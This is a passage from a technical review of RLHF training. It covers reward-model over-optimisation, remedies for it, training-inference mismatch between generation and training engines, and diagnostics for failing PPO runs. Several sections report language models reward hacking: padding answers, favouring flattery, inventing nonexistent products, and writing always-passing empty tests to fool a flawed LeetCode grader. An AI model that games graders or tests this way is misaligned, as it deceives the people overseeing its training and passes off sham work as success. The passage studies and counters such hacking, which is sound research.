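| Gemma2-2B | Reward hacking after about 10,000 steps, with a gradual fall in win rate | Win rate improves steadily |
| Gemma2-9B | Reward hacking from 1,500 steps; the proxy reward collapses after about 2,600 and the win rate falls to zero | Stable |
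| Llama3.1-8B | Reward hacking, then a collapse of both proxy reward and win rate between about 2,600 and 4,200 steps | Win rate stays above 60% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Gradual improvement | Gradual improvement |

These runs show two different failures. In the first, the policy exploits the reward model and the proxy reward keeps rising. In the second, the proxy reward collapses, which points to a fault in the optimisation because PPO is no longer optimising even the proxy. The team found PAR particularly useful for methods with a critic when the critic's value estimates became unstable, which fits the argument about outliers.

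PAR did little to improve the best checkpoint of a run. It mainly kept the policy good for longer, so the choice of when to stop mattered less. Two authors also judged 200 comparisons from the Gemma2-2B run with PAR. One preferred the policy's answer 70.0% of the time and the other 71.5%, close to GPT-5-nano's 68.5%. This agreement supports the automatic judge but doesn't test PAR against the raw score.

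With a single reference response, PAR also leaves the reward model's ranking of responses to a prompt unchanged. If a padded answer outranks a better one, it still will under PAR, so a policy can still learn to pad until the reward levels off. Zheng and colleagues' clipped rewards (2023) and the pass/fail reward from a frozen critic limit exploitation in a similar way and have the same weakness.

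*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) tested a cap on rewards without any training or critic. It used a reward model to steer Qwen3-8B's choice of each token, a method called ARGS. Strong steering with uncapped rewards increased the average reward, but the share of answers that GPT-4 judged at least as good as the alternative fell below 40%. Capping the reward at 2 per token prevented this. A cap can therefore reduce exploitation directly, as well as by stabilizing a critic.

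Rewards can also grow without limit when training sums many small ones. A process reward model scores each step of a solution. If three steps score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, the total is 1.9, and adding a filler step that scores 0.9 raises it to 2.8. Using the lowest score instead gives 0.2 with or without the filler. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* describes research in which replacing the sum with the minimum greatly reduced this kind of reward hacking.

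### When a small error would reverse the update

PAR discounts all high scores. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) instead try to identify which individual scores are unreliable. Training makes a response more or less likely depending on the sign of its advantage, so they ask how much the reward model would have to change to flip that sign.

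The last layer of a reward model usually computes $r = w \cdot h + b$, where $h$ is the list of numbers with which the network represents a response and $w$ holds the layer's weights. The method, SignCert-PO, builds on Dr.GRPO, a version of GRPO that subtracts the group's average reward without dividing by the standard deviation. If $\bar h$ is the average representation in the group, the advantage of response $j$ is $A_j = w \cdot (h_j - \bar h)$. Changing $w$ by a vector of length $\epsilon$ can change this advantage by at most $\epsilon\,\|h_j - \bar h\|$. The smallest change that flips the sign therefore has length

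$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\|h_j - \bar h\|}.$$

SignCert-PO assumes the worst change of length $\epsilon$ for each response and multiplies the advantage accordingly:

$$\tilde A_j = \left(1 - \frac{\epsilon}{\Delta_j}\right) A_j.$$

If two responses both have an advantage of 0.6 and lie at distances of 2 and 6 from the group's average representation, their radii $\Delta_j$ are 0.3 and 0.1. With $\epsilon = 0.15$, their adjusted advantages are 0.3 and −0.3. Training still reinforces the first response, but half as strongly, and now suppresses the second.

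The team chooses $\epsilon$ separately for each batch so that a fixed share of responses falls below it. In one set of experiments that share was 40%, and training reversed the direction of the update for all of those responses. The reversal applies to responses on either side of the group's average, so one that scored slightly below average can be reinforced.

The formula also implies that SignCert-PO is better suited to accidental errors than to strong, consistent biases. Because $A_j$ is the product of $w$ and $h_j - \bar h$, the radius equals the norm of $w$ times the absolute cosine of the angle between $w$ and $h_j - \bar h$. It therefore depends on the direction in which a response differs from the group, not on the size of its advantage. If the reward model has firmly learned to prefer long answers, the direction that represents answer length lies close to that of $w$, so a padded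 answer has a large radius and the method will miss the error.

Ono and colleagues tested it with Gao and colleagues' gold-model design. They used an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model for the 1-billion and 1.5-billion-parameter policies, and GPT-4.1 Nano for the larger ones. The three other remedies were an ensemble with uncertainty-weighted scoring, BSPO, which changes how the reward model is trained, and AdvPO, which estimates uncertainty using the reward model's training data. The table gives win rates against human-written responses.

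| Task and policy | Supervised model | Dr.GRPO | Best of the three other remedies | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 47.0% | 60.0% |
| Reddit summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 78.3% | 66.0% |
| Reddit summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 69.1% | 72.0% |
| Reddit summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 90.0% | 91.2% |
| AlpacaFarm instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 48.6% |
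| AlpacaFarm instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

On AlpacaFarm, ordinary Dr.GRPO made both policies worse than the supervised model, and SignCert-PO prevented this. SignCert-PO gained most with the smallest policy and reward model, but it gave no improvement on summaries with Qwen2.5 1.5B. The team selected each method's settings by the gold model's win rate. This makes the comparison between methods fairer, but someone without a gold model might not find such good settings.

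In the Pythia 1B runs, the reward model remained about 60% accurate on the policy's outputs under SignCert-PO, but its accuracy fell towards 50% under Dr.GRPO. SignCert-PO's extra calculation took almost no time. The method still needed the KL penalty, because gold reward collapsed under both methods when the penalty's weight was 0.001.

These experiments used no critic. In PPO, the sign of a token's advantage depends on the critic's value estimates as well as the reward, so errors in the critic could make the sign wrong even if it is robust to errors in the reward model.

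### Using the policy's own state to update the reward model

Limiting or discounting a score does not change the reward model, which becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from the reward model's training data. Anthropic addressed this in 2022 by collecting new comparisons roughly every week. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proposes a much cheaper update that requires no new labels.

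Their method, R2M, gives the reward model access to the policy's hidden states, the internal numbers from which the policy computes its next token. The team had found that two responses with the same preference label produced more similar hidden states than two with different labels, especially in the deeper layers. These states therefore seem to contain information about quality. A small added network extracts information from them and produces a second representation $\hat H$ of each response. R2M mixes it with the reward model's own representation $H$:

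$$H_{\text{final}} = (1-\omega_t)\,\hat H + \omega_t H, \qquad \omega_t = \max\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\cos\left(\tfrac{t}{T}\pi\right) + \tfrac{1}{2},\; \Omega\right).$$

Here $t$ is the current training step, $T$ is the total number of steps, and $\Omega$ is the minimum weight for the original representation. At the start, R2M uses only the original representation. Halfway through, the two have equal weight if $\Omega$ is at most 0.5.

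After each policy update, R2M trains the added network and the reward model's scoring layer and keeps the rest of the reward model frozen. It treats the highest-scoring response to each prompt as preferred to the lowest-scoring one and applies the usual Bradley-Terry loss. A second loss encourages the scores within a group to differ more clearly. R2M divides the scores by their standard deviation before computing this loss, so doubling all the gaps between scores has no effect on it, and the loss can only change the gaps' relative sizes.

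When pairs are chosen this way, the reward model's own scores determine the preference labels. Suppose it gives a padded answer 1.0 and three better ones 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. R2M labels the padded answer as preferred to the one that scored 0.4, and the update widens the gap between their scores. The hidden states may help the reward model detect how the policy has changed, but this loss provides no evidence that the ranking was wrong.

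Adding R2M to RLOO raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following, by 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points. Correcting for length reduced the gains to 2.9 to 6.1 points, so longer answers probably account for part of the improvement. The win rate on Reddit summaries rose by 6.3 points. Huang, Xia and colleagues also combined R2M with GRPO.

RLOO and GRPO have no critic, so these results may not carry over to PPO. In PPO, a reward model that changes during training would also change what the critic has to predict for the same text.

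### Merging experts into one reward model

Fu and Xue tried to make the reward model harder to exploit from the start, rather than updating it during training. Their merged reward model, UMM-RM, begins as a mixture of experts, with eight parallel blocks, called experts, in each layer. One shared expert processes every token with a fixed weight $\alpha$ of 0.75, and a small router selects two, four or six of the other seven for each token to supply the remaining weight.

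The merged layer's weights are

$$\Theta = \alpha\,\Theta_0 + (1-\alpha)\sum_{e=1}^{7} p_e\,\Theta_e,$$

where $\Theta_0$ belongs to the shared expert and the shares $p_e$ add up to 1. If the shares are equal, each of the seven other experts has only 3.6% of the total weight.

A short calibration fits the shares to 1,000 preference pairs, but it may barely move them from their equal starting values. It takes at most 200 steps with a learning rate of 0.0001. If the optimiser is Adam, as in the other training stages, the parameter behind each share can move by only about 0.02. The largest share would then be at most about 4% bigger than the smallest, and the result would be close to a plain average of the seven.

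The method depends on the experts making different errors, as WARM does with separately trained reward models. The results also depend on the shared expert. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the proxy reward rose late in training while the gold reward fell. With $\alpha = 0.9$, the final gold reward was the lowest of the four settings tested. The final gold reward was highest with $\alpha = 0.5$, although $\alpha = 0.75$ reached the highest peak.

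GPT-4.1 nano compared policies that PPO had trained against different reward models, all based on the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama. UMM-RM used either four or six routed experts per token.

| Reward model | Opponent | Win | Tie | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UMM-RM, six experts | Single ordinary reward model | 36.4% | 42.3% | 21.3% |
| UMM-RM, six experts | Supervised model, without PPO | 36.4% | 34.3% | 29.3% |
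| UMM-RM, six experts | Ensemble mean | 22.0% | 60.4% | 17.6% |
| UMM-RM, four experts | Ensemble mean | 11.8% | 71.1% | 17.1% |

These comparisons don't use the paper's gold reward model, which may share the proxies' errors. The advantage over a single reward model remained with a separate judge, but the lead over the ensemble mean was small and depended on the number of experts. PPO with the best UMM-RM model also beat the supervised model by only 7 points.

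The time saved over an ensemble is a stronger argument for the method. Training took about two hours, compared with one hour for an ordinary reward model and four hours for an ensemble of four models. After merging, scoring was as fast as with an ordinary reward model, while the ensemble took four times as long.

It is less clear that merging prevents reward hacking. With six experts, the gold reward peaked and then declined under the merged model but generally kept rising under the unmerged version. In that case, merging saved computation but may have reduced robustness somewhat.

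### Different assumptions about error

The four methods would respond differently to the same overrated answer, because each assumes something different about the reward model's errors.

| Method | Assumption about errors | Algorithm in the tests | Compared with | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAR | Extreme scores deserve less trust than moderate ones | PPO, A2C and GRPO | Raw scores, other ways of reshaping rewards, DPO | Language models, with 200 comparisons checked by two authors |
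| SignCert-PO | A small change to the last layer would reverse a wrong update | Dr.GRPO | Dr.GRPO, an ensemble, BSPO and AdvPO | The gold model that labelled the training data |
| R2M | The highest and lowest scores in a group are in the right order | RLOO and GRPO | The same algorithms without R2M | AlpacaEval 2 and summary win rates |
| UMM-RM | Experts make different errors | PPO | A single reward model, ensembles and WARM | A larger reward model and GPT-4.1 nano |

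If a reward model consistently prefers flattery, any of these assumptions may fail. PAR would limit the extra reward for flattery, which helps when honest answers already score well. SignCert-PO would treat a strong preference for flattery as reliable, R2M could use the preference to label new pairs, and UMM-RM would keep it if all the experts shared it. Correcting this bias requires information from outside the reward model, such as new comparisons or a test for flattery.

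The reported gains can't be used to rank the methods, because the policies, data and judges differ and only PAR and UMM-RM were tested with PPO. PAR is the easiest to recommend for PPO-based RLHF, because it needs only reference responses and addresses a known problem for the critic.

### Exploiting tests and graders

A program that checks answers has no learned bias toward flattery or length, so many teams working on reasoning dropped the KL penalty. But the program checks only what its developers thought to specify. Wang and colleagues point out that a program that checks only final answers gives the same reward to sound reasoning and to a lucky guess with an invented explanation. Agents that write and run code may also be able to rewrite the tests or change the records used to grade them.

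Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, measured reward hacking on medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO, which has no critic, and used a program instead of a learned reward model to supply the reward. The grader was deliberately flawed in that it accepted a `run_tests()` function that the policy could write, and gave full reward if the function ran without an error. An empty test therefore earned as much reward as a correct solution.

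GRPO can spread such a discovery quickly because it gives rare successes large advantages. If one of 16 responses to an unsolved problem happens to contain an empty test and the others get no reward, that response gets an advantage of 3.9. A critic wouldn't prevent this, since it would learn to predict the exploit's reward like any other.

Zhao and colleagues counted a response as a hack if its solution was wrong and it defined a test that always passed. The table gives results under the training system prompt, which described the model as a programmer. Separate hidden tests measured accuracy.

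| Training method | Correct solutions | Hacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 0% |
| GRPO without a KL penalty | 45.4% | 49.8% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty of weight 0.05 | 40.7% | 0% |
| Inoculation prompting | 39.1% | 42.7% |
| Persona-preserving regularization | 44.2% | 0.2% |

After ordinary GRPO, correct solutions and hacks together made up 95% of responses, so the policy had almost no reward left to gain from the flawed grader. Hacking was even more common, at 53.6%, under a system prompt that explicitly prohibited it. Inoculation prompting, which asks for hacking during training in the hope that the policy won't hack when it isn't asked to, reduced the rate only slightly here.

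The KL penalty eliminated hacking but also most of the improvement in accuracy, probably because it held the policy close to a model that could not yet solve the problems. This agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding that the penalty acts much like early stopping. The effect on accuracy is less certain than the effect on hacking, because accuracy after ordinary GRPO had a standard deviation of 6.3 points, nearly as large as its gain over the untrained model. Under the model's default prompt, ordinary GRPO did not improve accuracy.

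Persona-preserving regularization moves the KL penalty to a different prompt. GRPO trains the policy under the programmer prompt $s_{\text{train}}$, while the penalty compares the policy with the reference model under the default prompt $s_0$:

$$L = L_{\text{GRPO}}(s_{\text{train}}) + w\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\text{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_0, x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s_0, x)\big)\Big].$$

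The policy can then change freely under the programmer prompt as long as its default behaviour stays much the same. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this makes the exploit less likely under every prompt, so GRPO rarely samples it and has little chance to reinforce it.

Another of their experiments supports this explanation. When they trained Qwen3-4B on written examples of hacking, a similar penalty cut hacking under other prompts from 69.5% to 10.7%, but hacking under the training prompt remained at 74.2%. The penalty no longer prevented the model from learning the exploit once the training data supplied it directly. The method may therefore offer little protection against exploits that the reference model already produces often, because the penalty does not push the model to produce them less.

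## Running and monitoring the four models today

The remedies so far depend on someone noticing a failing run and working out which model is at fault. This is difficult partly because the policy usually runs in two programs, one for generating text and one for training, which compute slightly different probabilities for the same text.

### Where the models run

Text generation produces responses one token at a time and needs GPU memory for the intermediate results of every response in progress, while training processes whole responses at once and needs memory for gradients and optimiser state. Most teams therefore use a separate program for each, such as vLLM for generation and FSDP, a part of PyTorch that splits a model across GPUs, for training.

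Microsoft's DeepSpeed-Chat (2023) ran generation and training on the same GPUs, switching the policy's layout between the two stages. OpenRLHF could spread the four models over separate groups of GPUs, with vLLM generating the responses. HybridFlow, whose open-source version is the library verl, made placement a setting, so engineers can put models on the same GPUs or separate ones without rewriting the algorithm. In *Lecture 4* of his RLHF course, Lambert describes verl as very popular for training on verifiable rewards and notes that OpenRLHF, which began with RLHF, is also used for this.

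Each way of assigning GPUs to generation and training has a drawback. Suppose generation takes 60 seconds per batch and training takes 30. If the two stages have separate GPUs and take turns, a round lasts 90 seconds, and the training GPUs sit idle for two-thirds of it. If the stages overlap, a round lasts 60 seconds, but the policy generating the next batch is at least one update behind the one being trained. Lambert considers a slight lag usually harmless. If the stages share GPUs, none sit idle waiting for the other stage, but the programs must swap weights in and out of the same memory.

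The frozen models are the easiest to place because PPO needs the reference model's probabilities and the reward model's score only once per response. Engineers can move both models out of GPU memory during the updates. The critic has to stay there because it makes new predictions at every gradient step. Keeping a separate copy of a 7-billion-parameter policy for generating responses adds 14 GB to the 252 GB calculated earlier for four networks of that size.

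### One policy, two sets of probabilities

Taking turns does not guarantee that the training data come from the current policy. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed that vLLM and FSDP can give the same token different probabilities even with the same weights. The programs use different code for the same mathematics. Computers also round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and the order can depend on how many responses the engine is processing at once. Lower-precision numbers, which make generation faster, increase the difference between the probabilities.

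*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from Qwen3-8B. After the words "The problem states", vLLM's most likely token was "that", while the training system gave its highest probability, 56%, to a colon and a blank line. Most other tokens in the sentence had nearly the same probability in both systems. In a training run with a smaller model, the average gap was also small, but the largest gap in a batch could reach 1.0 in log probability, which means the probabilities differed by a factor of 2.7.

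Small differences in log probability add up over a long response. If the two programs' log probabilities differ by a random 0.01 or so per token, their totals for 10,000 tokens typically differ by about 1, so the probabilities they assign to the whole response differ by a factor of about 2.7.

The policy gradient assumes that the text comes from the distribution whose gradient it uses. Call the training system's distribution $p$ and the generation engine's $q$, and write $s = \nabla_\theta \log p(a)$ for the gradient of a token's log probability. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, split the average update at one position into two terms:

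$$\mathbb{E}_q[A\,s] = \mathbb{E}_q[A]\;\mathbb{E}_q[s] + \text{Cov}_q(A, s).$$

If $q = p$, the average of $s$ is zero and the first term disappears. Otherwise, the first term pulls the policy towards the generation engine's distribution where the average advantage is positive, and pushes it away where the average advantage is negative.

Suppose only two tokens are possible. The training system gives each a probability of 0.5, but the engine samples the first token 60% of the time. If the trainable parameter is the first token's log odds, the gradient of the sampled token's log probability, $s$, is 0.5 for the first token and −0.5 for the second. Its average is $0.6 \times 0.5 - 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.1$. If both tokens have an advantage of 1, the average update should be zero because neither is better. Instead it is 0.1, which makes the first token more likely.

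The mismatch also causes errors in the critic's forecast at the current token to bias the update, even at $\lambda = 1$. Normally, these errors add only noise. The experiments described next use no critic, so they don't measure the size of this effect.

### Weighting tokens or dropping them

The standard correction multiplies each token's term by its importance weight, $p/q$. In the two-token example, the weights are 0.83 and 1.25, and the average update returns to zero. But a token that the engine gave a very low probability can have a very large weight and dominate the batch. Truncated importance sampling therefore replaces the weight with $\min(p/q,\, C)$, where $C$ is a cap such as 2.

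IcePop drops suspicious tokens instead. Wei and colleagues used it for both PPO and GRPO, with the objective

$$J = \mathbb{E}_t\big[M(p_t/q_t)\,\hat A_t\big],$$

where $p_t$ is the probability that the policy in training gives to token $t$, and $q_t$ is the probability that the generation engine gave it when writing the response. $M$ leaves a ratio between 0.5 and 5 unchanged and replaces any other ratio with zero. The table applies both corrections to four invented tokens.

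| Probability in generation | Probability in training | Ratio | Weight capped at 2 | IcePop weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

The cap keeps every token in the update but undercorrects the two whose ratios exceed it. IcePop fully corrects the second token but excludes the last two from the update. Both methods leave some bias in exchange for less noise.

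A single cap also sets the same ratio limit for confident and uncertain tokens. Killian (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, found that the mismatch shifts a token's log odds by an amount whose distribution hardly depends on the token's probability. Doubling the odds raises a probability from 0.10 to 0.18, a ratio of 1.8, but from 0.90 to only 0.95, a ratio of 1.05. A cap of 2 cannot affect a token that the engine gave a probability above 0.5. Killian's method caps the shift in log odds instead, which gives confident tokens a tighter ratio limit.

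These ratios combine engine differences with changes in the policy since the batch was generated. verl's documentation separates the two by defining three policies: the one that generated the text, the one PPO's clipping measures against, and the one being trained. An importance weight corrects for the gap between the first two, and clipping limits how far training moves the policy from the second.

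### What the mismatch does to a run

To measure how much mismatched probabilities harm training, the team behind the Qwen3-8B example built VeXact, a generation engine whose probabilities match FSDP's bit for bit. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics with REINFORCE, once with vLLM and once with VeXact. With vLLM, training reward began to decline after step 280, falling from 0.57 to 0.26, and validation reward fell from 0.29 to 0.07. With VeXact, training reward reached 0.75 and validation reward reached 0.53.

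GRPO runs with a 1.7-billion-parameter model also failed under vLLM, and the usual monitoring did not reveal the failure. In one run, the training system recomputed the old policy's probabilities, as many implementations do. Reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps, while the estimated KL divergence between the old and current policies stayed close to that of the healthy VeXact run. Using vLLM's own probabilities for the old policy instead did not prevent the decline. The most successful correction capped the weights of individual tokens and discarded whole responses whose accumulated mismatch was too large. With this correction, training closely tracked the VeXact run, whose reward stayed near 0.93.

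The right correction depends on the cause. Li, Zhou and Lan trained Qwen3-0.6B for 40 steps on a number puzzle. In one set of runs the generation engine used 8-bit numbers, and in another it kept the initial weights throughout. Training with matched data raised accuracy from 8.2% to 46.5%.

| Correction | 8-bit generation | Outdated weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| PPO's clipping | 26.2% | 0.0% |
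| Importance weights capped at 2 | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centring | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Capped weights and score centring | 46.0% | 32.0% |

Score centring subtracts the average of $s$ under the generation engine's distribution and so removes the first term in the equation above. That was enough for the 8-bit engine, whose error stays about the same size throughout training. Outdated weights are harder to correct because each biased update widens the gap that biases the next one. Forty steps without a refresh is an extreme delay, and the models were tiny, so the ranking is more informative than the percentages. PPO's clipping did not help in either case, but its reference here was the policy just before each batch. Li, Zhou and Lan attribute clipping's success with outdated weights in other work to a different reference.

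Engineers can also remove the numerical gap at its source. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) describes GPU code that fixes the order of additions in both programs. This gave identical probabilities for every token and higher rewards on grade-school mathematics, but fixing the order usually makes generation slower. Weighting tokens takes less compute and may be enough for many teams, since *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems* reports that truncated weights kept training stable even when generation used aggressively reduced precision.

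### Signals to record

Identifying a fault requires reading more than one of the usual training curves. The table lists the signals that most PPO libraries already record, plus one for the mismatch.

| Signal | Movement to investigate | What it may mean | Benign explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | A sudden steep rise | The policy has found an exploit | Real improvement, or easier prompts |
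| Held-out reward model or judge | Flat or falling while the proxy rises | Over-optimisation | Small sample, or the judge's own bias |
| KL from the reference model | A jump, or a persistently negative value | Oversized updates, or wrong probabilities | Gradual growth is normal |
| Response length | A steady climb | Padding | The prompts need more detail |
| Entropy | A rapid drop | The policy writes in only a few ways, as in pattern collapse | Growing confidence in good answers |
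| Perplexity of the policy's own text | A rapid drop | Repeated phrases | A lower sampling temperature |
| Clip fraction | Above half of all tokens | The policy moves too far on each batch | More gradient steps per batch |
| Critic loss | A sustained rise | Forecasts lag behind the policy | Rewards have become larger or more varied |
| Explained variance | Below zero | Forecasts are worse than a constant | Returns in the batch hardly vary |
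| Critic gradient norm | Repeated spikes | A few noisy prompts dominate the update | One unusual batch |
| Truncation rate | A climb towards 100% | The policy has stopped finishing answers | Harder prompts, or too low a limit |
| Effective sample size | A fall towards one half | The generation and training policies have diverged | A few rare tokens in a small batch |

Effective sample size measures how evenly the importance weights $w$ are spread:

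$$\text{ESS} = \frac{(\text{mean of } w)^2}{\text{mean of } w^2}.$$

The normalized effective sample size equals 1 if all the importance weights are the same. Importance weights of 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 2.8 give 0.48, so four tokens carry about as much information as two. Li, Zhou and Lan copy the current model weights to the generation engine whenever the value for outdated model weights drops below one half. In their runs with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, importance weighting began to fail at the same step that this value fell below one half. The *training inference mismatch* guide for swift, another training library, describes a setting that records these diagnostics without changing the updates.

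Lambert gives illustrative healthy ranges, such as a KL divergence that grows gradually to between 2 and 5 and a clip fraction of 5–30%, but warns that they vary with the model and task. For example, he lists a KL above 10 as unhealthy, but OpenAI's successful summarisation policies of 2020 ended at 14 and 18 nats. He also lists a clip fraction of zero as unhealthy, although it is the correct value when PPO takes a single gradient step per batch. A team learns more by comparing a run with its own earlier successful runs than with these ranges.

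Explained variance can also be low when the critic is working correctly. Suppose the reward is 1 or 0, and the policy succeeds 10% of the time on half the prompts and 90% of the time on the rest. Even a perfect critic can predict only these two averages before the first token, so its explained variance at that point is 0.64. If every prompt had a 50% success rate, that value would be 0. A high value doesn't guarantee that training is going well either. In one of the failed runs in the EasyPPO experiments, explained variance approached 1 after the policy had collapsed.

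If the text comes from the policy's distribution, the logarithm of perplexity should roughly equal the average entropy per token. A persistent gap suggests that the sampling settings or the two engines differ, so the code is measuring one distribution on text from another.

Some bugs leave all of these curves looking plausible. Lambert's examples include training on the prompt's tokens, training on padding, and attaching the reward to the last position in the batch instead of the response's last real token. An engineer can catch the misplaced reward by running the code on a response of four or five tokens and checking the advantages by hand.

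### Tests that isolate the faulty model

Once a signal looks wrong, the next step is to hold most of the system still and test one part. The comparison between engines should come first, because wrong probabilities undermine every later test. An engineer takes saved responses, computes each token's probability in both programs with the same weights, and looks at the largest gaps as well as the average. The programs must exchange token numbers, because converting text back into tokens can split words differently. If the generation engine was running older weights, a third calculation separates the two causes:

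$$\log p_\theta - \log q = \big(\log p_\theta - \log p_{\text{old}}\big) + \big(\log p_{\text{old}} - \log q\big),$$

where $p_{\text{old}}$ is the training system's probability under the older weights. The first bracket measures the delay and the second measures the engine. An even simpler check is available before the first update, when the policy and reference model have the same weights. The KL penalty should then be zero at every token.

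The team tests the reward model by scoring saved responses from several checkpoints with a second reward model. The second model should have a different pretrained base and, if possible, different training comparisons, so that the two are less likely to share errors. Both sets of scores need a common scale, such as standard deviations of the supervised model's scores. As in Anthropic's 2022 test with split data, a growing gap between the scores is more informative than agreement, so a small blind comparison by people is still worth paying for.

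The critic needs two tests. In the first, the team freezes the policy, samples a fixed set of responses and trains the critic on the observed returns, holding out some prompts. If the critic can't fit the training responses, the likely causes are a coding error, a poor learning rate or a network that is too small. If it fits them but fails on the held-out prompts, it needs more data. If it succeeds on both but fails during PPO, the policy may be changing too fast, or a low $\lambda$ may be making the critic train too heavily on its own predictions. Value pretraining already trains the critic on a frozen policy's returns, so many teams can run this test with existing code.

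The second test replaces the critic's predictions with averages over sampled continuations, as VinePPO does during training. The policy generates 16 continuations for each of 100 half-finished responses, or 1,600 in total. The reward model scores them, and the team subtracts any KL penalties that the critic also has to predict. If the scores for each response have a standard deviation of 1, each average has a standard error of 0.25, so small differences from the critic's predictions could be sampling noise. The team can then recompute the advantages using the averages and count how many change sign. A short training run with the averages in place of the critic's predictions gives stronger evidence. If the problem disappears, the critic was probably the cause.

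Zhou and colleagues used a related test on saved checkpoints to find out which prompts disturbed the critic. They calculated the critic's gradient separately for each of 512 responses at three checkpoints, then grouped the responses by how much rewards varied for the same prompt. Prompts with the most variable rewards tended to give the largest gradients, especially at later checkpoints, a pattern that an average gradient norm would have hidden.

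### A run in which reward rises and quality falls

The following numbers are invented. A team trains a chat model with PPO and a learned reward model. Every 200 steps, it collects 200 blind comparisons between the chat model and the supervised model. Both reward models' scores are in standard deviations above the supervised model's average.

| Step | Proxy reward | Second reward model | People prefer the policy | KL (nats) | Average length (tokens) | Explained variance |
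|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 50% | 0 | 210 | 0.35 |
| 200 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 62% | 6 | 240 | 0.55 |
| 400 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 60% | 14 | 330 | 0.60 |
| 600 | 2.1 | 0.4 | 47% | 25 | 460 | 0.65 |

The human percentages have standard errors of about 3.5 points, so the difference between steps 200 and 400 could easily be chance, but the drop from 60% to 47% probably isn't. The proxy reward shows no sign of that drop. The second reward model gives an earlier warning, because its score barely rises between steps 200 and 400 while the proxy reward gains 0.7.

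The team first compares the two engines on 500 saved responses. The effective sample size is 0.99 and no token has a large gap, so the engines are an unlikely cause. The team then compares the critic's forecasts at 100 points with averages over 64 continuations. Most forecasts are close to the averages, and using the averages instead changes the sign of only 6% of the advantages. The critic predicts the proxy reward well, so it is also an unlikely cause.

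The last test compares answers of similar length. Between steps 200 and 600 the proxy reward rises by 1.3 overall but by only 0.2 within length groups, so about 85% of the gain came with longer answers. Reading a sample confirms that the later answers repeat themselves. The reward model is overrating length, and a better critic would only help the policy exploit that error more efficiently.

The critic would have been the most likely cause if the proxy reward had stalled or fallen along with the human ratings, and short runs with sampled values had made the reward rise again.

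### A taxonomy from small PPO runs

*When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026) classifies failures by comparing two checkpoints' answers to the same prompt. The categories depend on whether the learned reward and a judge's score go up or down.

| Learned reward | Judge's score | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Stable alignment |
| Up | Down | Reward hacking |
| Down | Down | Optimisation collapse |
| Down | Up | Proxy under-alignment |
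| Unchanged | Unchanged | Conservative stagnation |

A separate label, evaluator gaming, applies when two judges' scores move in opposite directions. The judges, a Claude model and, by default, GPT-4o mini, each rated helpfulness from 1 to 10. Abahana compared how the policies, which were about the size of GPT-2, answered 64 prompts across 61 checkpoint records.

In one example, a policy first answered a question about tax software by naming TurboTax and H&R Block. A later checkpoint recommended "UberTax" and "LyftTax", which don't exist. The learned reward rose from −0.38 to −0.20, while the judges' ratings dropped from 6 and 7 to 2 and 4.

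PPO without a KL penalty had the highest rate of reward hacking, at 14.5% (37 of 256 comparisons). Subtracting a measure of the reward model's uncertainty from the reward lowered the rate to about 11%, but the confidence intervals for the reduction included zero. The supervised and DPO policies showed no reward hacking, though in most of their comparisons neither score changed.

The 14.5% may be mostly noise. Both scores moved in 120 of the 256 comparisons, and if they had moved up or down at random, about 30 of the 120 would have counted as reward hacking. The observed 37 isn't clearly higher. Abahana used one rating per answer and counted changes of almost any size. Requiring a change of at least 0.2 cut the number of cases across all settings from 127 to 86.

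The case for examining individual prompts is stronger. In 3 of 12 settings, some prompts showed reward hacking even though the checkpoint averages showed none. Abahana also trained a simple classifier to predict hacking from measurements at the earlier checkpoint. It caught 79% of later cases, but five out of six alarms were false, and the test included prompts it had seen in training. The classifier can therefore help choose answers for human review, but its alarms don't justify stopping a run.

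The taxonomy barely covers critic collapse. The listed training setup has a moving average of rewards as its baseline and no critic, so these runs were simpler than PPO with four networks. If reward and quality fall together, the cause could be a bad critic, a high learning rate, or an error in the code.

### IR3: inferring the reward from behaviour

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, look for reward hacking after training, without access to the reward model. They sample answers to the same prompts from the model before and after RLHF, then train a new network $R$ to recognise the later model's answer. With one answer $y^+$ from the later model and four answers $y_j^-$ from the earlier one, the loss is

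$$L = -\log \frac{e^{R(x,y^+)}}{e^{R(x,y^+)} + \sum_{j=1}^{4} e^{R(x,y_j^-)}}.$$

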